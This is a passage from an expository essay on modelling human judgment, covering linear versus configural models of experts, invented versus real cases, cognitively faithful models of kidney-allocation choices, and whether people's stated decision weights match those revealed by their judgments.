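Researchers of the time often tried to settle such questions by fitting an additive equation and a multiplicative one to the same judgments and taking whichever correlated more highly as the better account of the judge. Einhorn found that the multiplicative equation fit better for 32 of 37 people ranking hypothetical jobs, and Goldberg found that the additive one fit better for all 29 clinicians. Birnbaum showed that this comparison can favor the wrong equation. His clinician's ratings are exactly multiplicative if one measures each test score from the right zero point, but the standard multiplicative equation uses the scores'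 own zero and correlates only 0.90 with the ratings.

He then built an example of the opposite error. The rating of a job rises by one point whenever either of two cues doubles, so the effects of the cues simply add. The multiplicative equation correlates 0.998 with these ratings and the linear one 0.933. The linear equation fits less well because it adds the same amount for each extra unit of a cue. Birnbaum warned that people often respond to numbers such as incomes in roughly the way the example describes. If Einhorn's participants did so, their judgments could have been additive.

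The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between judges and clones. Dawes describes a 1976 study by Robert Libby, in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby found that 77 percent of the officers outperformed their clones. Many of the ratios had very skewed distributions, so Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the clones to the same judgments. Then 72 percent of the clones outperformed their officers.

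Birnbaum's remedy is to show the judge every combination of two cues' values and plot the ratings against one cue, with a separate line for each value of the other. The effects add if the lines are parallel, but not if they converge or cross. An admissions office can't draw this plot from its old files, because too many of the combinations never occurred among its applicants. Norman Anderson and James Shanteau also criticised the reliance on correlations in their 1977 paper *Weak Inference with Linear Models*.

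### Invented pigs and photographed pigs

In 1978 Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau compared the two kinds of evidence using seven livestock experts. As Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe the study, the experts first rated the breeding quality of 64 hypothetical pigs, each described by 11 cues that Phelps and Shanteau varied independently of one another. Between 9 and 11 of the cues had a statistically significant effect on each expert's ratings. Two months later the same experts rated the breeding quality of eight pigs from photographs, and also rated each pig on the 11 cues. Fewer than three cues had a significant effect on their ratings of breeding quality from the photographs.

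The study can't establish that the experts need only a few cues when looking at real animals, though this is plausible because good features tend to occur together. Eight cases are too few to estimate 11 weights, however the experts made their judgments. For the photographs, the researchers also used stepwise regression, which adds cues one at a time and stops when the next one makes no detectable difference. An expert who considered all 11 cues could easily have produced the same result as one who looked at two.

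Correlations between cues make the weights harder to estimate precisely. Suppose the officer with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a consistency of 0.8, and the correlations between her cues are 0.5. If her scores are also measured in standard deviations, her weights are about 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A regression on 100 of her files has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.24 on the difference between any two weights. That is enough to show that test scores count more than letters, but not that they count more than grades or selectivity. Reducing the margin to 0.10, the gap between neighbouring weights, would take about 570 files.

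When every pair of cues has the same correlation r, the number of files needed is proportional to 1/(1 − r). With the same weights and the same amount of noise, the researcher studying the officer would need fewer than 300 files if the cues were independent and about 2,800 if they correlated 0.9. The best argument for inventing cases is that the researcher can remove these correlations. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 98 studies with hypothetical cases, and 76 of them did this by combining cue values systematically.

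Breaking the correlations between cues may make some of the cases absurd. An officer might have to score an applicant with nearly perfect test scores and failing grades from one of the most selective colleges. Brunswik's example was a "bearded lady". Only two of the 76 studies screened out unrealistic combinations. Brunswik also thought that people cope with an uncertain world by letting one cue stand in for another, which makes sense only when the cues are correlated. If we break the correlations, we may get a precise estimate of a policy that the officer made up for the exercise.

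It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared judgments of invented and real cases, with mixed results. San Diego judges setting bail seemed to use three cues in invented cases and only one in court. Members of the public rating shopping centres showed the opposite pattern, with 4 significant cues in invented cases and 10 in real ones. For nineteen arbitrators in pay disputes, the cues that could be compared had the same order of importance in both kinds of cases. The studies' methods differ so much that it is hard to say why the results conflict.

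Even a precise weight depends on the files it came from. In the officer's original equation, an increase of one standard deviation was worth 3.75 points for grades and 6 for the test. If next year's applicants have more varied grades, with a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.25, an increase of one standard deviation in grades will be worth 6.75 points. Grades will then appear to be her main concern, although the equation hasn't changed. Shanteau found that theories of judgment differ on whether a cue's weight should include its range, and that none of the methods he reviewed measures pure importance.

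The most direct evidence that predictive accuracy can't determine which weights a person uses comes from a 1990 study by William Moore and Morris Holbrook, which Dhami and colleagues also describe. Sixty-two business students rated how likely they would be to buy various cars, first with independent cues and again a month later with cues correlated in a plausible way. The weights on two of the five cues differed significantly between the two sets of ratings. Yet both sets of weights predicted the students' ratings of 17 other cars equally well. That test alone can't show which weights, if either, the students would use in a showroom.

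## What is lost when the meaning of one cue depends on another?

A weighted sum gives each cue the same effect in every case. In the admissions officer's equation, ten more points on the GRE always add one point to the score, whether the applicant's grades are excellent or poor. But she might look closely at the test only when the grades are poor. No single weight on the test can then describe her judgment, because how much the test matters to her depends on the grades. Psychologists call this *configural judgment*.

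Meehl believed that skilled clinicians, unlike beginners, interpret one cue in light of others. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, quotes a talk in which Meehl compared clinicians with a linear formula for telling psychotic from neurotic patients. Meehl thought that students use a nearly linear rule with poor weights and apply it inconsistently, so the formula should beat them. He thought skilled clinicians also have imperfect weights and are sometimes inconsistent, but they read the pattern of scores. On the MMPI, the test that Goldberg's clinicians read, he expected this to help enough for them to beat the formula. If he was right, a linear clone of a skilled clinician loses the pattern reading that gives her an advantage over the formula.

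### A rule that requires both cues

Suppose an officer says yes only to applicants who have both research experience and a strong reference letter. If a yes counts as 1, a no counts as 0, and the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common, the weighted sum that best fits her decisions is −0.25 + 0.5 × research + 0.5 × letter.

| Research experience | Strong letter | Officer | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
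| No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |

The equation's scores correlate 0.82 with the officer's decisions, higher than the 0.77 Goldberg found for his typical clinician. But she treats an applicant with only one of the two cues exactly like an applicant with neither, while the equation gives that applicant a score halfway between the scores for neither and both.

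Whether this matters depends on how the university uses the scores. If it admits everyone above 0.5, the clone's decisions match hers perfectly. If it uses the scores to rank rejected applicants for a waiting list, the ranking will reflect preferences she doesn't have.

The correlation also depends on who applies. If 90% of applicants have research experience, 90% have a strong letter, and the two are independent, the best weighted sum correlates 0.97 with her decisions. Her rule has not changed, but few of these applicants would reveal it.

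A weighted sum does this well because neither cue ever counts against an applicant. If the officer instead said yes only to applicants with exactly one of the two cues, each cue would help an applicant who lacked the other and hurt one who had it. With four equally common kinds of applicant, the best weighted sum would then give everyone 0.5, which would not separate the applicants the officer accepted from those the officer rejected. In *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, Ganzach (1998) credits Dawes and Bernard Corrigan with the general argument that when each cue always moves the judgment in the same direction, nonlinear terms will explain little that a linear model does not, even if the true rule is nonlinear.

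Requiring both cues is an extreme case of a *conjunctive* rule, in which the judgment depends mostly on the worst cues, so good cues can't offset a bad one. In a *disjunctive* rule, it depends mostly on the best cues, or more generally on the highest ones. Einhorn proposed equations for both in 1970. His conjunctive equation was the multiplicative one that fitted most of the people ranking jobs in his later study. Cues of 5 and 5 have the same sum as 9 and 1, but their product is 25 instead of 9, so multiplying penalises the uneven pair. But Birnbaum showed that a better fit for that equation doesn't prove that people were following the rule.

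### The search for configural judges

In the 1960s researchers began using analysis of variance to look for configural judgment. They invented cases that combined the cues' values systematically, then divided the variation in a judge's ratings into shares. Each cue has a share for its average effect, called a main effect. The variation that these separate effects can't explain is assigned to combinations of cues and called an interaction.

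Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer used the technique in 1968 to study how radiologists decide from the signs on an X-ray whether a stomach ulcer is malignant. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, reports that the radiologists often used signs in combination, but that a weighted sum still predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. Brown and Solomon (1989), in *Configural Information Processing in Audit Evidence Evaluation*, say the interactions accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in total, which they call one of the highest shares in the psychological literature. They also describe a 1974 study by Robert Ashton of how auditors evaluate a company's internal controls. Fewer than 9 percent of the possible two-cue interactions were statistically significant, and all of them together accounted for an average of 6.4 percent of the variation.

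In 1968, Wiggins and Hoffman compared linear and configural models of the 29 clinicians in Meehl's data and classed 16 of the clinicians as configural. But according to Ganzach, they found no systematic difference between the experts and the novices, although Meehl's theory predicts one.

The simplest reading of these results is that experts' judgments are nearly linear, even when experts describe them differently. Hoffman drew roughly this conclusion in 1968, writing that the linear effects left little variation beyond what unreliability would produce. He wasn't happy with it, because judges so often reported using patterns. He also warned that an "undirected search" for patterns in a limited set of data was "virtually doomed to disappointment." That suggests a second reading, that the patterns exist but the methods and tasks hid them.

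### Small percentages and large effects

Slovic's study shows how the percentages can mislead. He asked two young stockbrokers to rate invented companies, each described by 11 facts with two possible values, such as a high or low dividend yield. He cut the 2,048 possible companies to 128 by assuming that patterns of three or more facts hardly mattered. If the brokers did use such patterns, the analysis would have counted most of them as noise.

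Interactions accounted for 7 percent of the variation in one broker's ratings and 5 percent in the other's. But shares of variation depend on the squares of the effects. If one effect moves a rating by 4 points and another moves it by 1, the smaller effect makes up 20 percent of the total movement but only about 6 percent of the variation. When Slovic compared the effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27 percent of the total for the first broker and 19 percent for the second.

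A weighted sum can't even approximate one of the interactions. The first broker liked a high dividend when profit margins were falling and disliked it when they were rising. He explained that a good dividend makes up for poor prospects, whereas a growing company that pays one probably isn't investing enough in its growth. This is plausible, but he gave the explanation after seeing a graph of his own ratings. He had explained just as fluently why each of the 11 facts was important, yet several had no significant effect on his ratings. Two other interactions, both involving trading volume, are better evidence than his explanation because they had almost the same form for both brokers, whose ratings otherwise correlated only 0.32.

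Brown and Solomon also point out that if each cue always points the same way, the interaction between two cues can't account for more of the variation than the weaker cue does by itself. The officer who requires both research experience and a strong letter is at this limit, with each cue accounting for a third of the variation and the interaction for the remaining third. So even for a judge who gives no credit for one cue without the other, an analysis of variance attributes two thirds of the variation to the cues separately.

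### A pattern predicted in advance

Brown and Solomon also thought that earlier researchers had given auditors tasks with no good reason to use patterns, so they looked for a task that had one. An auditor who wants to know whether customers really owe a company the money it claims can ask the customers to confirm their debts, or can check the sales records and later payments. Either procedure gives good evidence, but adds little once the other has been done. A competent auditor's estimate of the risk should therefore fall sharply after the first procedure, whichever it is, and only slightly further after the second.

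Ninety-five auditors, each with three or four years' experience, received 16 checklists showing which of five procedures a colleague had completed. They rated the risk from 0 to 100. For 79 of the auditors, at least one interaction accounted for more than 4 percent of the variation in their ratings. The predicted interaction appeared in 46 auditors' ratings, and the next most common in 24. Where the predicted interaction appeared, it accounted for an average of 12.7 percent of the variation, and in 45 of the 46 cases it had the predicted form.

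The figure of 79 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the design had 16 ratings and 15 effects to estimate, which left no separate measure of noise, and the 4 percent cutoff was a rule of thumb from a pilot study. If noise made up 15 percent of an auditor's variation, each effect would pick up about 1 percent on average, and more than a third of auditors would have at least one of the ten interactions above 4 percent by chance. But on the same assumption, only about four of the 95 auditors would show the predicted interaction by chance, and 46 did. The researchers may have encouraged that interaction somewhat by having the auditors think about the purpose of each procedure before rating the checklists.

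Leaving out the interaction changed the predicted risk by an average of 8.8 points across the 45 auditors. Among the nine with the largest changes, the full model predicted a risk of about 18 when both procedures had been completed, while the model without the interaction predicted 2.5, because it subtracted the full benefit of each procedure. An audit firm using such a clone would estimate its risk as much lower than its own auditors did. The interaction's share of the variation was only a rough guide to how much the predictions changed. For one auditor the share was 18 percent but the change was 1.6 points, while for another the share was 6 percent and the change was 11.5 points.

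The task mattered in other studies too. Dracup, in a thesis on how people learn to classify cases, found that an equally weighted sum described their decisions well in simple tasks. When the cues were related very differently in the two groups they had to tell apart, their decisions seemed to include nonlinear elements. Edgell, Harbison and colleagues, in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, trained 181 students to distinguish two strains of flu, with feedback on each of 400 invented patients. In one version, a symptom identified the strain with 90 percent accuracy when a second symptom had one value, but was useless when the second had the other. The students learned to use the combination, but they relied on it less than on the first symptom alone, although the two were equally informative. On a scale from 0 for no use to 0.5 for total dependence, their use of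 the combination averaged 0.04 or 0.07, depending on the symptoms involved, and their use of the first symptom alone averaged 0.21 or 0.11. In another version, one symptom showed which of two others to consult, and average use of the combination rose to 0.11.

Many experiments also give the judge cues that somebody else has already coded. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* shows a limit of this method. Radiologists read difficult chest films with invented clinical histories that suggested either a lung infection or a healthy patient. The history affected both their diagnoses and the features they reported seeing on the film. In that case the cues combine before either has a fixed value, and an analysis that starts with a list of coded signs can't detect this.

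### Reading the scatter of a profile

Meehl's clinicians worked from 11 scales, which form 55 possible pairs, and nobody knew which pairs mattered. Ganzach's *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) blames the earlier failures on a lack of good nonlinear models. He added one term to the usual equation, the *scatter* of a patient's scores, which measures how far they spread around the patient's own average. Suppose two patients have the same average, but one has two moderate scores and the other has one high and one low. A linear judge who weights the two scales equally rates both patients the same. A judge who follows a disjunctive rule rates the second patient as more disturbed, because the high score counts for more than the low one.

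In his 1997 analysis, Ganzach found a significant effect of scatter for 25 of the 29 clinicians. All 25 gave extra weight to the more pathological scores. The effect was about 50 percent larger for the 13 staff psychologists than for the 16 trainees, and the four clinicians who showed no significant effect were all trainees. Ganzach suggests that training teaches clinicians to look for illness. So Meehl was right that experts rely more on patterns, at least on this one. But the staff psychologists' ratings were no more accurate, correlating 0.285 with the diagnoses against 0.281 for the trainees' ratings. Adding scatter to a clinician's equation also raised the proportion of variation it explained by only about 0.01, from nearly 0.6.

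The effect may not be configural. Uneven profiles will also get higher ratings if each extra point on a scale counts for more at the high end. For example, squaring the scores before adding them gives 50 for a patient with scores of 5 and 5 and 82 for one with 9 and 1, although neither score affects the weight of the other. Ganzach prefers the configural explanation because it accounts for similar results in other tasks without requiring a new set of scales for each. Under either explanation, a plain weighted sum gives these patients the wrong ratings.

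A clone's owner would also want to know whether the patterns help predict the diagnoses. Goldberg had tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly applied to the MMPI, and only one was significantly related to what a linear formula failed to explain in the diagnoses. In his 1998 paper, Ganzach instead took two patterns he had already found in the clinicians' ratings, the scatter among the scales linked to psychosis and the scatter among those linked to neurosis, and tested whether they predicted the diagnoses. They might, because under the rules of the time one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, even if the others were missing.

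Adding the two patterns to Goldberg's best linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one group of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Clinicians who relied more on the first pattern also tended to have higher residual agreement, so some of the insight that a linear clone loses can be identified. But it is far too little to vindicate Meehl. The formula alone was far more accurate than the typical clinician, whose correlation was 0.28. The pattern that the experts relied on most, overall scatter, had no detectable relation to the diagnoses, although the test had less than a 10 percent chance of finding an effect that small.

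### Who should get the kidney?

Moral judgments have no diagnosis to check against, so nobody can excuse a clone's departures from the judge by showing that they improve accuracy. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about which patients should receive donated kidneys. Participants imagined advising a hospital committee, discussed which facts about a patient were relevant, and then chose between two patients in each of three pairs, explaining their reasons.

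Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Several considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some participants gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached that range.

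Some of the participants' rules were configural, meaning that the effect of one cue depended on the others. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in another because the patients in the first pair were closer on everything else. A threshold on one cue isn't configural, because the cue has the same effect whatever the others are.

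The reasons people gave may not fully explain how they decided. When the researchers showed them five descriptions of decision strategies, many picked the one that gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. Also, each person made only three choices, which is far too few to test any model.

### A model that learns thresholds

Some of the same researchers then built a model for such rules and fitted it to much larger sets of choices. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins, Keswani and colleagues describe a two-stage process. The first stage replaces each cue's value with a score, which can jump at a threshold, level off or stay at zero. The second stage adds up each patient's scores and converts the difference between the totals into a probability of choosing one patient over the other, using the same formula as reward models.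 To allow for configural judgment, the researchers let one cue, which they chose separately for each decision-maker, change how the model scores the others.

They also proved which assumptions lead to this form. If the order of presentation doesn't matter, and the probability of choosing A over C is determined by the probabilities for A over B and B over C, then, with one technical condition, each patient must have a single total and choices depend only on the difference between totals. If the effect of changing two cues is also determined by the effects of changing each one alone, the total must be a sum of separate scores for the cues.

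Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 55 people from two studies. Over ten days, these people had made an average of about 383 usable choices each in the first study and 330 in the second. They also invented five decision-makers who followed rules like those in the interviews, and generated 1,000 choices for each. They fitted every model to 70 percent of a person's choices and tested it on the rest. The average proportion of choices that each model predicted correctly was:

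| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The two-stage model did about as well as a weighted sum for real people. It did clearly better only for simulated people, who were designed to follow thresholds and similar rules. One simulated person gave a patient one point for having dependents, one for having waited more than six years, and one for being the patient who would gain more years of life, with random noise added. The model's scores showed both thresholds, so it can recover such rules when they exist.

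The model described one real participant in the first study as caring most about dependents and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes. Having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and extra decades of life counted only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression also picked out dependents and drinking and gave little weight to past crimes, but it missed the other details. If two patients both had dependents, a linear clone would favour the one who would live longer, while this person, if the description is right, wouldn't care about the difference.

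The evidence for the two-stage model is weak. It predicted 78 percent of this person's choices and logistic regression predicted 76 percent, a gap smaller than the variation from one random split of the data to another. Hoffman's warning applies here too, since a more detailed formula can fit the choices without describing how the person made them. The patients in this study had only zero, one or two dependents, so a threshold is hard to distinguish from a gradual levelling off.

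Some rules from the interviews don't fit the model. One participant looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 13 and has one, and C would gain 16 and has none. A beats B and B beats C on dependents, because the years in each pair are close. But C beats A on years, because they are six years apart. No set of totals can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A neural network that reads both patients' details together could learn this rule, but it isn't clear that it should. Cousins and colleagues say their assumptions describe how people would ideally decide, and they leave open whether an AI should follow that ideal or the process people actually use.

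### The price of flexibility

More flexible models need more data because they have more numbers to estimate. The first kidney study used four cues with three possible values each. A weighted sum has four weights to estimate. Giving each value its own score requires eight numbers, and letting one cue change the scores of the other three raises this to 20. Giving every possible patient a separate total would capture any pattern that a total can express, but it would require 80.

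The problem grows quickly with the number of cues. Suppose a pattern adds about one percentage point of explained variation, as scatter did for Meehl's clinicians. A researcher who already knew which pattern to test would need about 320 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If she tested all 55 pairs of MMPI scales, and raised her standard of proof to avoid false alarms, she would need about 700. This is why Brown and Solomon's advance prediction and Ganzach's single scatter term were so useful. The neural network in the kidney studies had the same difficulty. It was less accurate than a weighted sum for the 40 people in the second study, but more accurate for the simulated people, who supplied three times as many choices and followed less linear rules.

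A model with built-in assumptions needs less data. Cousins and colleagues required each cue's score to move in only one direction, and their model reached high accuracy with fewer choices than competing models, especially for the simulated people. But a model can't learn a pattern that its assumptions rule out.

Flexibility can also make a clone harder to understand. Keswani and colleagues argue that a neural network might predict moral choices well, but that explanations produced afterwards are unlikely to show that it weighs factors as people do. One of their participants worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. Weighted sums and lists of rules are easier to inspect, but weighted sums can't express thresholds, and lists might need an unmanageable number of rules, different for each person. The two-stage model is a compromise, since its scores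 fit on a few small graphs that the person could check and dispute. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can understand those graphs.

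## Do the weights people state match the weights their judgments reveal?

An expert can check her clone's weights only if she knows her own. Since about 1960, psychologists have tested whether people know their own weights by asking them to state them and comparing the answers with the weights inferred from their judgments. The results matter to anyone who builds a clone from a person's own description, for example by writing that person's stated priorities into a prompt.

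In the usual test, the researcher estimates the judge's revealed weights from the scores she gave, then asks her to divide 100 points among the cues by how much each one influenced her. Those points are her stated weights. Suppose the admissions officer's revealed weights are 40 for test scores, 30 for grades, 20 for selectivity and 10 for letters, but her stated weights are 30, 28, 22 and 20. She ranks the cues correctly but thinks letters count twice as much as they do.

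### Early evidence of poor insight

Early researchers often reported that people misstated the weights they used. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) describes a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, in which people judged the future growth of underdeveloped countries from four facts about each. The weights people stated were more even than the weights fitted to their judgments. Individuals also said they used far more facts than had statistically significant weights in their judgments. In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research and concluded that judges overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones.

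Experience may widen the gap between the weights people state and the weights their judgments reveal. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, had stockbrokers and students evaluate stocks described by eight facts. The brokers' average stated weights correlated 0.34 with their average revealed weights, compared with 0.79 for the students. Slovic suggested that the students had learned the task recently and were still aware of its steps, while the brokers had come to judge stocks more or less automatically.

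This evidence is thin because each correlation is calculated from only eight pairs of weights, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Slovic and colleagues asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of a method. The students' figure may also be too high. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, point out that averaging weights across people cancels individual errors, which makes a group look more accurate than its members are.

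The best-known case against self-knowledge is a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have influenced them, as an outsider might. But a shopper would not think of position as a reason for buying stockings, whereas the admissions officer knows that she is using grades and test scores, and the question is only how much each one counts.

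### Two measurements that can both be wrong

Stated and revealed weights can differ even when the judge has insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes the comparison as two attempts to recover the same policy, one through the researcher's statistics and the other through the judge's description. Either attempt can fail, but researchers usually assume that the statistics are right and the judge is wrong.

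Regression can miss cues that a judge uses. Rakow showed this by taking a formula that used seven cues to estimate the probability that a university would offer an applicant a place, and analysing its estimates with the same regression he used for human judges. The regression detected only five of the cues. A person who followed this formula and truthfully reported using seven cues would have seemed to be exaggerating.

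The same thing could easily happen to the admissions officer. Suppose her consistency is 0.8, her cues all correlate 0.5 with one another, and the researcher has 100 of her files. The regression will find no statistically significant weight on letters about three times in four. In those cases, the researcher would wrongly conclude that she was mistaken in saying she uses letters.

The way researchers express revealed weights can also make an honest judge's stated weights look wrong. After Slovic's two stockbrokers had rated the 128 invented companies, each stated their weights by dividing 100 points among the 11 facts. Slovic compared these points with two measures of each fact's revealed weight: its effect on the broker's average rating and its share of the variation in the ratings. The second measure squares the effects, which exaggerates the differences between them. For Broker A, near-term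 prospects mattered 5 times as much as the past year's performance by the first measure and about 26 times as much by the second.

Broker A's stated weights were extremely close to the first measure, and Broker B's were less close. Both brokers' weights were far from the second measure. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer the first measure, because experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. That is reasonable, but it assumes that experts have this insight, which the comparison was meant to test.

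Hoffman and Summers both used an index called relative weight, which multiplies a cue's regression weight by its correlation with the judgments. If the cues are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations, those two numbers are the same, so the index is the square of the weight. Squaring can by itself produce the classic error, in which judges seem to overstate minor cues. A judge whose true weights are 40, 30, 20 and 10 gets relative weights of about 53, 30, 13 and 3. If she reports her true weights exactly, she will seem to overstate her least important cue threefold. Positive correlations between cues shrink the distortion. If every pair correlates 0.5, her largest and smallest relative weights are about 43 and 8.

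Dividing 100 points also assumes that the judge adds up weighted cues. Rakow and his colleagues showed mental health practitioners descriptions of several ways of judging and asked which resembled their own. Many chose ones in which some cues can't make up for others, or in which what they look at next depends on what they have already found. A judge can't describe such a policy accurately by dividing points. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) supports this explanation. Regression reproduced people's judgments better than their stated weights did, but the two methods' predictions were highly correlated when the policy a person described was essentially linear.

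### Predicting the judge from her own description

John and Edwards argue that researchers should compare the evaluations that two sets of weights produce, because those are what a decision depends on. Their review describes a 1975 study by Cook and Stewart that did this for applicants for financial aid and for graduate school. Cook and Stewart collected stated weights in seven different ways and calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings each set could explain. The averages were:

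| Task | Equal weights | Stated weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid (3 cues) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Graduate admissions (7 cues) | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Equal weights are an important baseline because even arbitrary weights often predict a judge well. Stated weights closed about two thirds of the gap between equal and fitted weights for financial aid, and about half of it for graduate admissions. So people knew something about their own priorities, though less than a regression could find. Of the seven methods, dividing 100 points worked best.

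In a field study of job preferences by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford (1971), predictions from stated weights correlated about equally well with the evaluations of experienced people (0.62) and inexperienced people (0.67). Predictions from fitted weights differed much more, with correlations of 0.80 for experienced people and 0.41 for inexperienced people. The regression probably had too few consistent judgments from the inexperienced people to estimate their weights well. In such a case, asking people for their weights is better than fitting an equation to their judgments. The results therefore don't clearly show that experience reduces insight, even though fitted weights predicted better than stated weights only for the experienced people.

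After reviewing this and other research, John and Edwards called the conclusions of the 1971 review "no longer justifiable". They then tried to settle the matter by teaching people a policy with known weights. *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (1978) describes how they taught 17 students to price diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat weight. Each student estimated 100 prices and saw the "true" price after each estimate. In the first experiment, each extra rating point for carat weight added 400 to the price, compared with 200 for cut, 100 for clarity and 50 for colour. The students later stated the weights themselves, and prices calculated from their answers corresponded closely to prices calculated from the true weights.

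John and Edwards consider this strong evidence that people are aware of their own thinking, but the test was fairly easy to pass. With these weights and uncorrelated cues, a student who had learned only the order of importance, and weighted the cues 4, 3, 2 and 1, would produce prices that correlate 0.97 with the true ones. The students could also have learned a rule about diamonds without learning anything about themselves. Three of the nine students in the first experiment stated weights that didn't fit how they had priced the last 50 diamonds.

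Researchers have also asked people to recognise their policy instead of describing it. Building on their 1989 experiment, Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, showed people an array of policies and asked them to pick out their own, which they did well above chance. This suggests that some of the poor performance in earlier studies came from the difficulty of putting a policy into numbers.

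In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among those of other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognize her fitted policy may therefore just have trouble telling one list of weights from another.

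### Choosing homes and films

Recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge, though it comes from members of the public making everyday choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, Americans recruited online made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. The researchers asked people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them they would have to report it.

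Morris and colleagues fitted the standard weighted sum as well as models in which a person relies on a single feature, gives equal weight to every feature she cares about, or notes which option is better on each feature but not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which made six possible methods in all. The weighted sum best described only 40 percent of participants, so earlier studies that assumed it for everyone probably misdescribed many people.

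After making their choices, people rated how much each feature had mattered and said whether they had used each shortcut.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

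About half the people in the home studies used a single feature, and those who named it correctly got a correlation of 1, which raised the average. But the table shows that the other participants were also fairly accurate. Random guessing among the six methods would have been right 17 percent of the time.

It is less clear whether so many people would normally choose a home by a single feature. Cash and Oppenheimer criticise the classic studies for demanding more than 100 judgments, because tired participants may fall back on simple strategies. Morris and colleagues, who used 100 choices, acknowledge that repetition may have led people to use methods that are easy to report.

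A high correlation between stated and fitted weights can also hide the classic error of overstating minor cues. John and Edwards note that weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999. Morris and colleagues therefore measured the gap between stated and fitted weights on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap averaged 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

People could have reached these answers without introspection, by remembering what they had chosen and working out what must have mattered to them. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all the choices that one earlier participant had made, and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' answers correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who made the choices. Observers who resembled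 the participant in age, race and similar respects did no better than others. The gap is good evidence that people know something about their choices that an observer doesn't learn from the choices alone. But the participants may have drawn on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they hate small homes, and Morris and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

The results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32.

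Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including people's own ratings of how insightful they are. The admissions officer's confidence that she knows her policy is therefore a poor reason to trust her description of it, and a developer would have to test whether the description matches her judgments.

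Cash and Oppenheimer designed a shorter test that might suit this purpose. Participants make 14 choices, each among three homes described by six features, and then say what percentage of their decision depended on each feature. The researchers estimate each person's weights with a statistical model that also uses the other participants' choices, so a few choices per person are enough. The model can also represent a preference for a home that is neither too small nor too large. In the first study, 239 people took the test twice, a day or two apart, and the researchers found that it measured self-knowledge reliably. The test gave similar results in four kinds of decision. In the third study, people who knew their weights better were more satisfied with their choices, though this correlation can't show that self-knowledge was the reason.

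This evidence doesn't show that experts know their own weights. Someone choosing a home is expressing a preference, sees all the features in a table, and reports on her choices minutes later. An admissions officer reads essays and letters over several months and tries to predict how students will turn out. Morris and colleagues also warn that people may be unaware of their social biases or unwilling to reveal them, and those biases are among the weights a university would most want to find.

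### Which weights should a clone follow?

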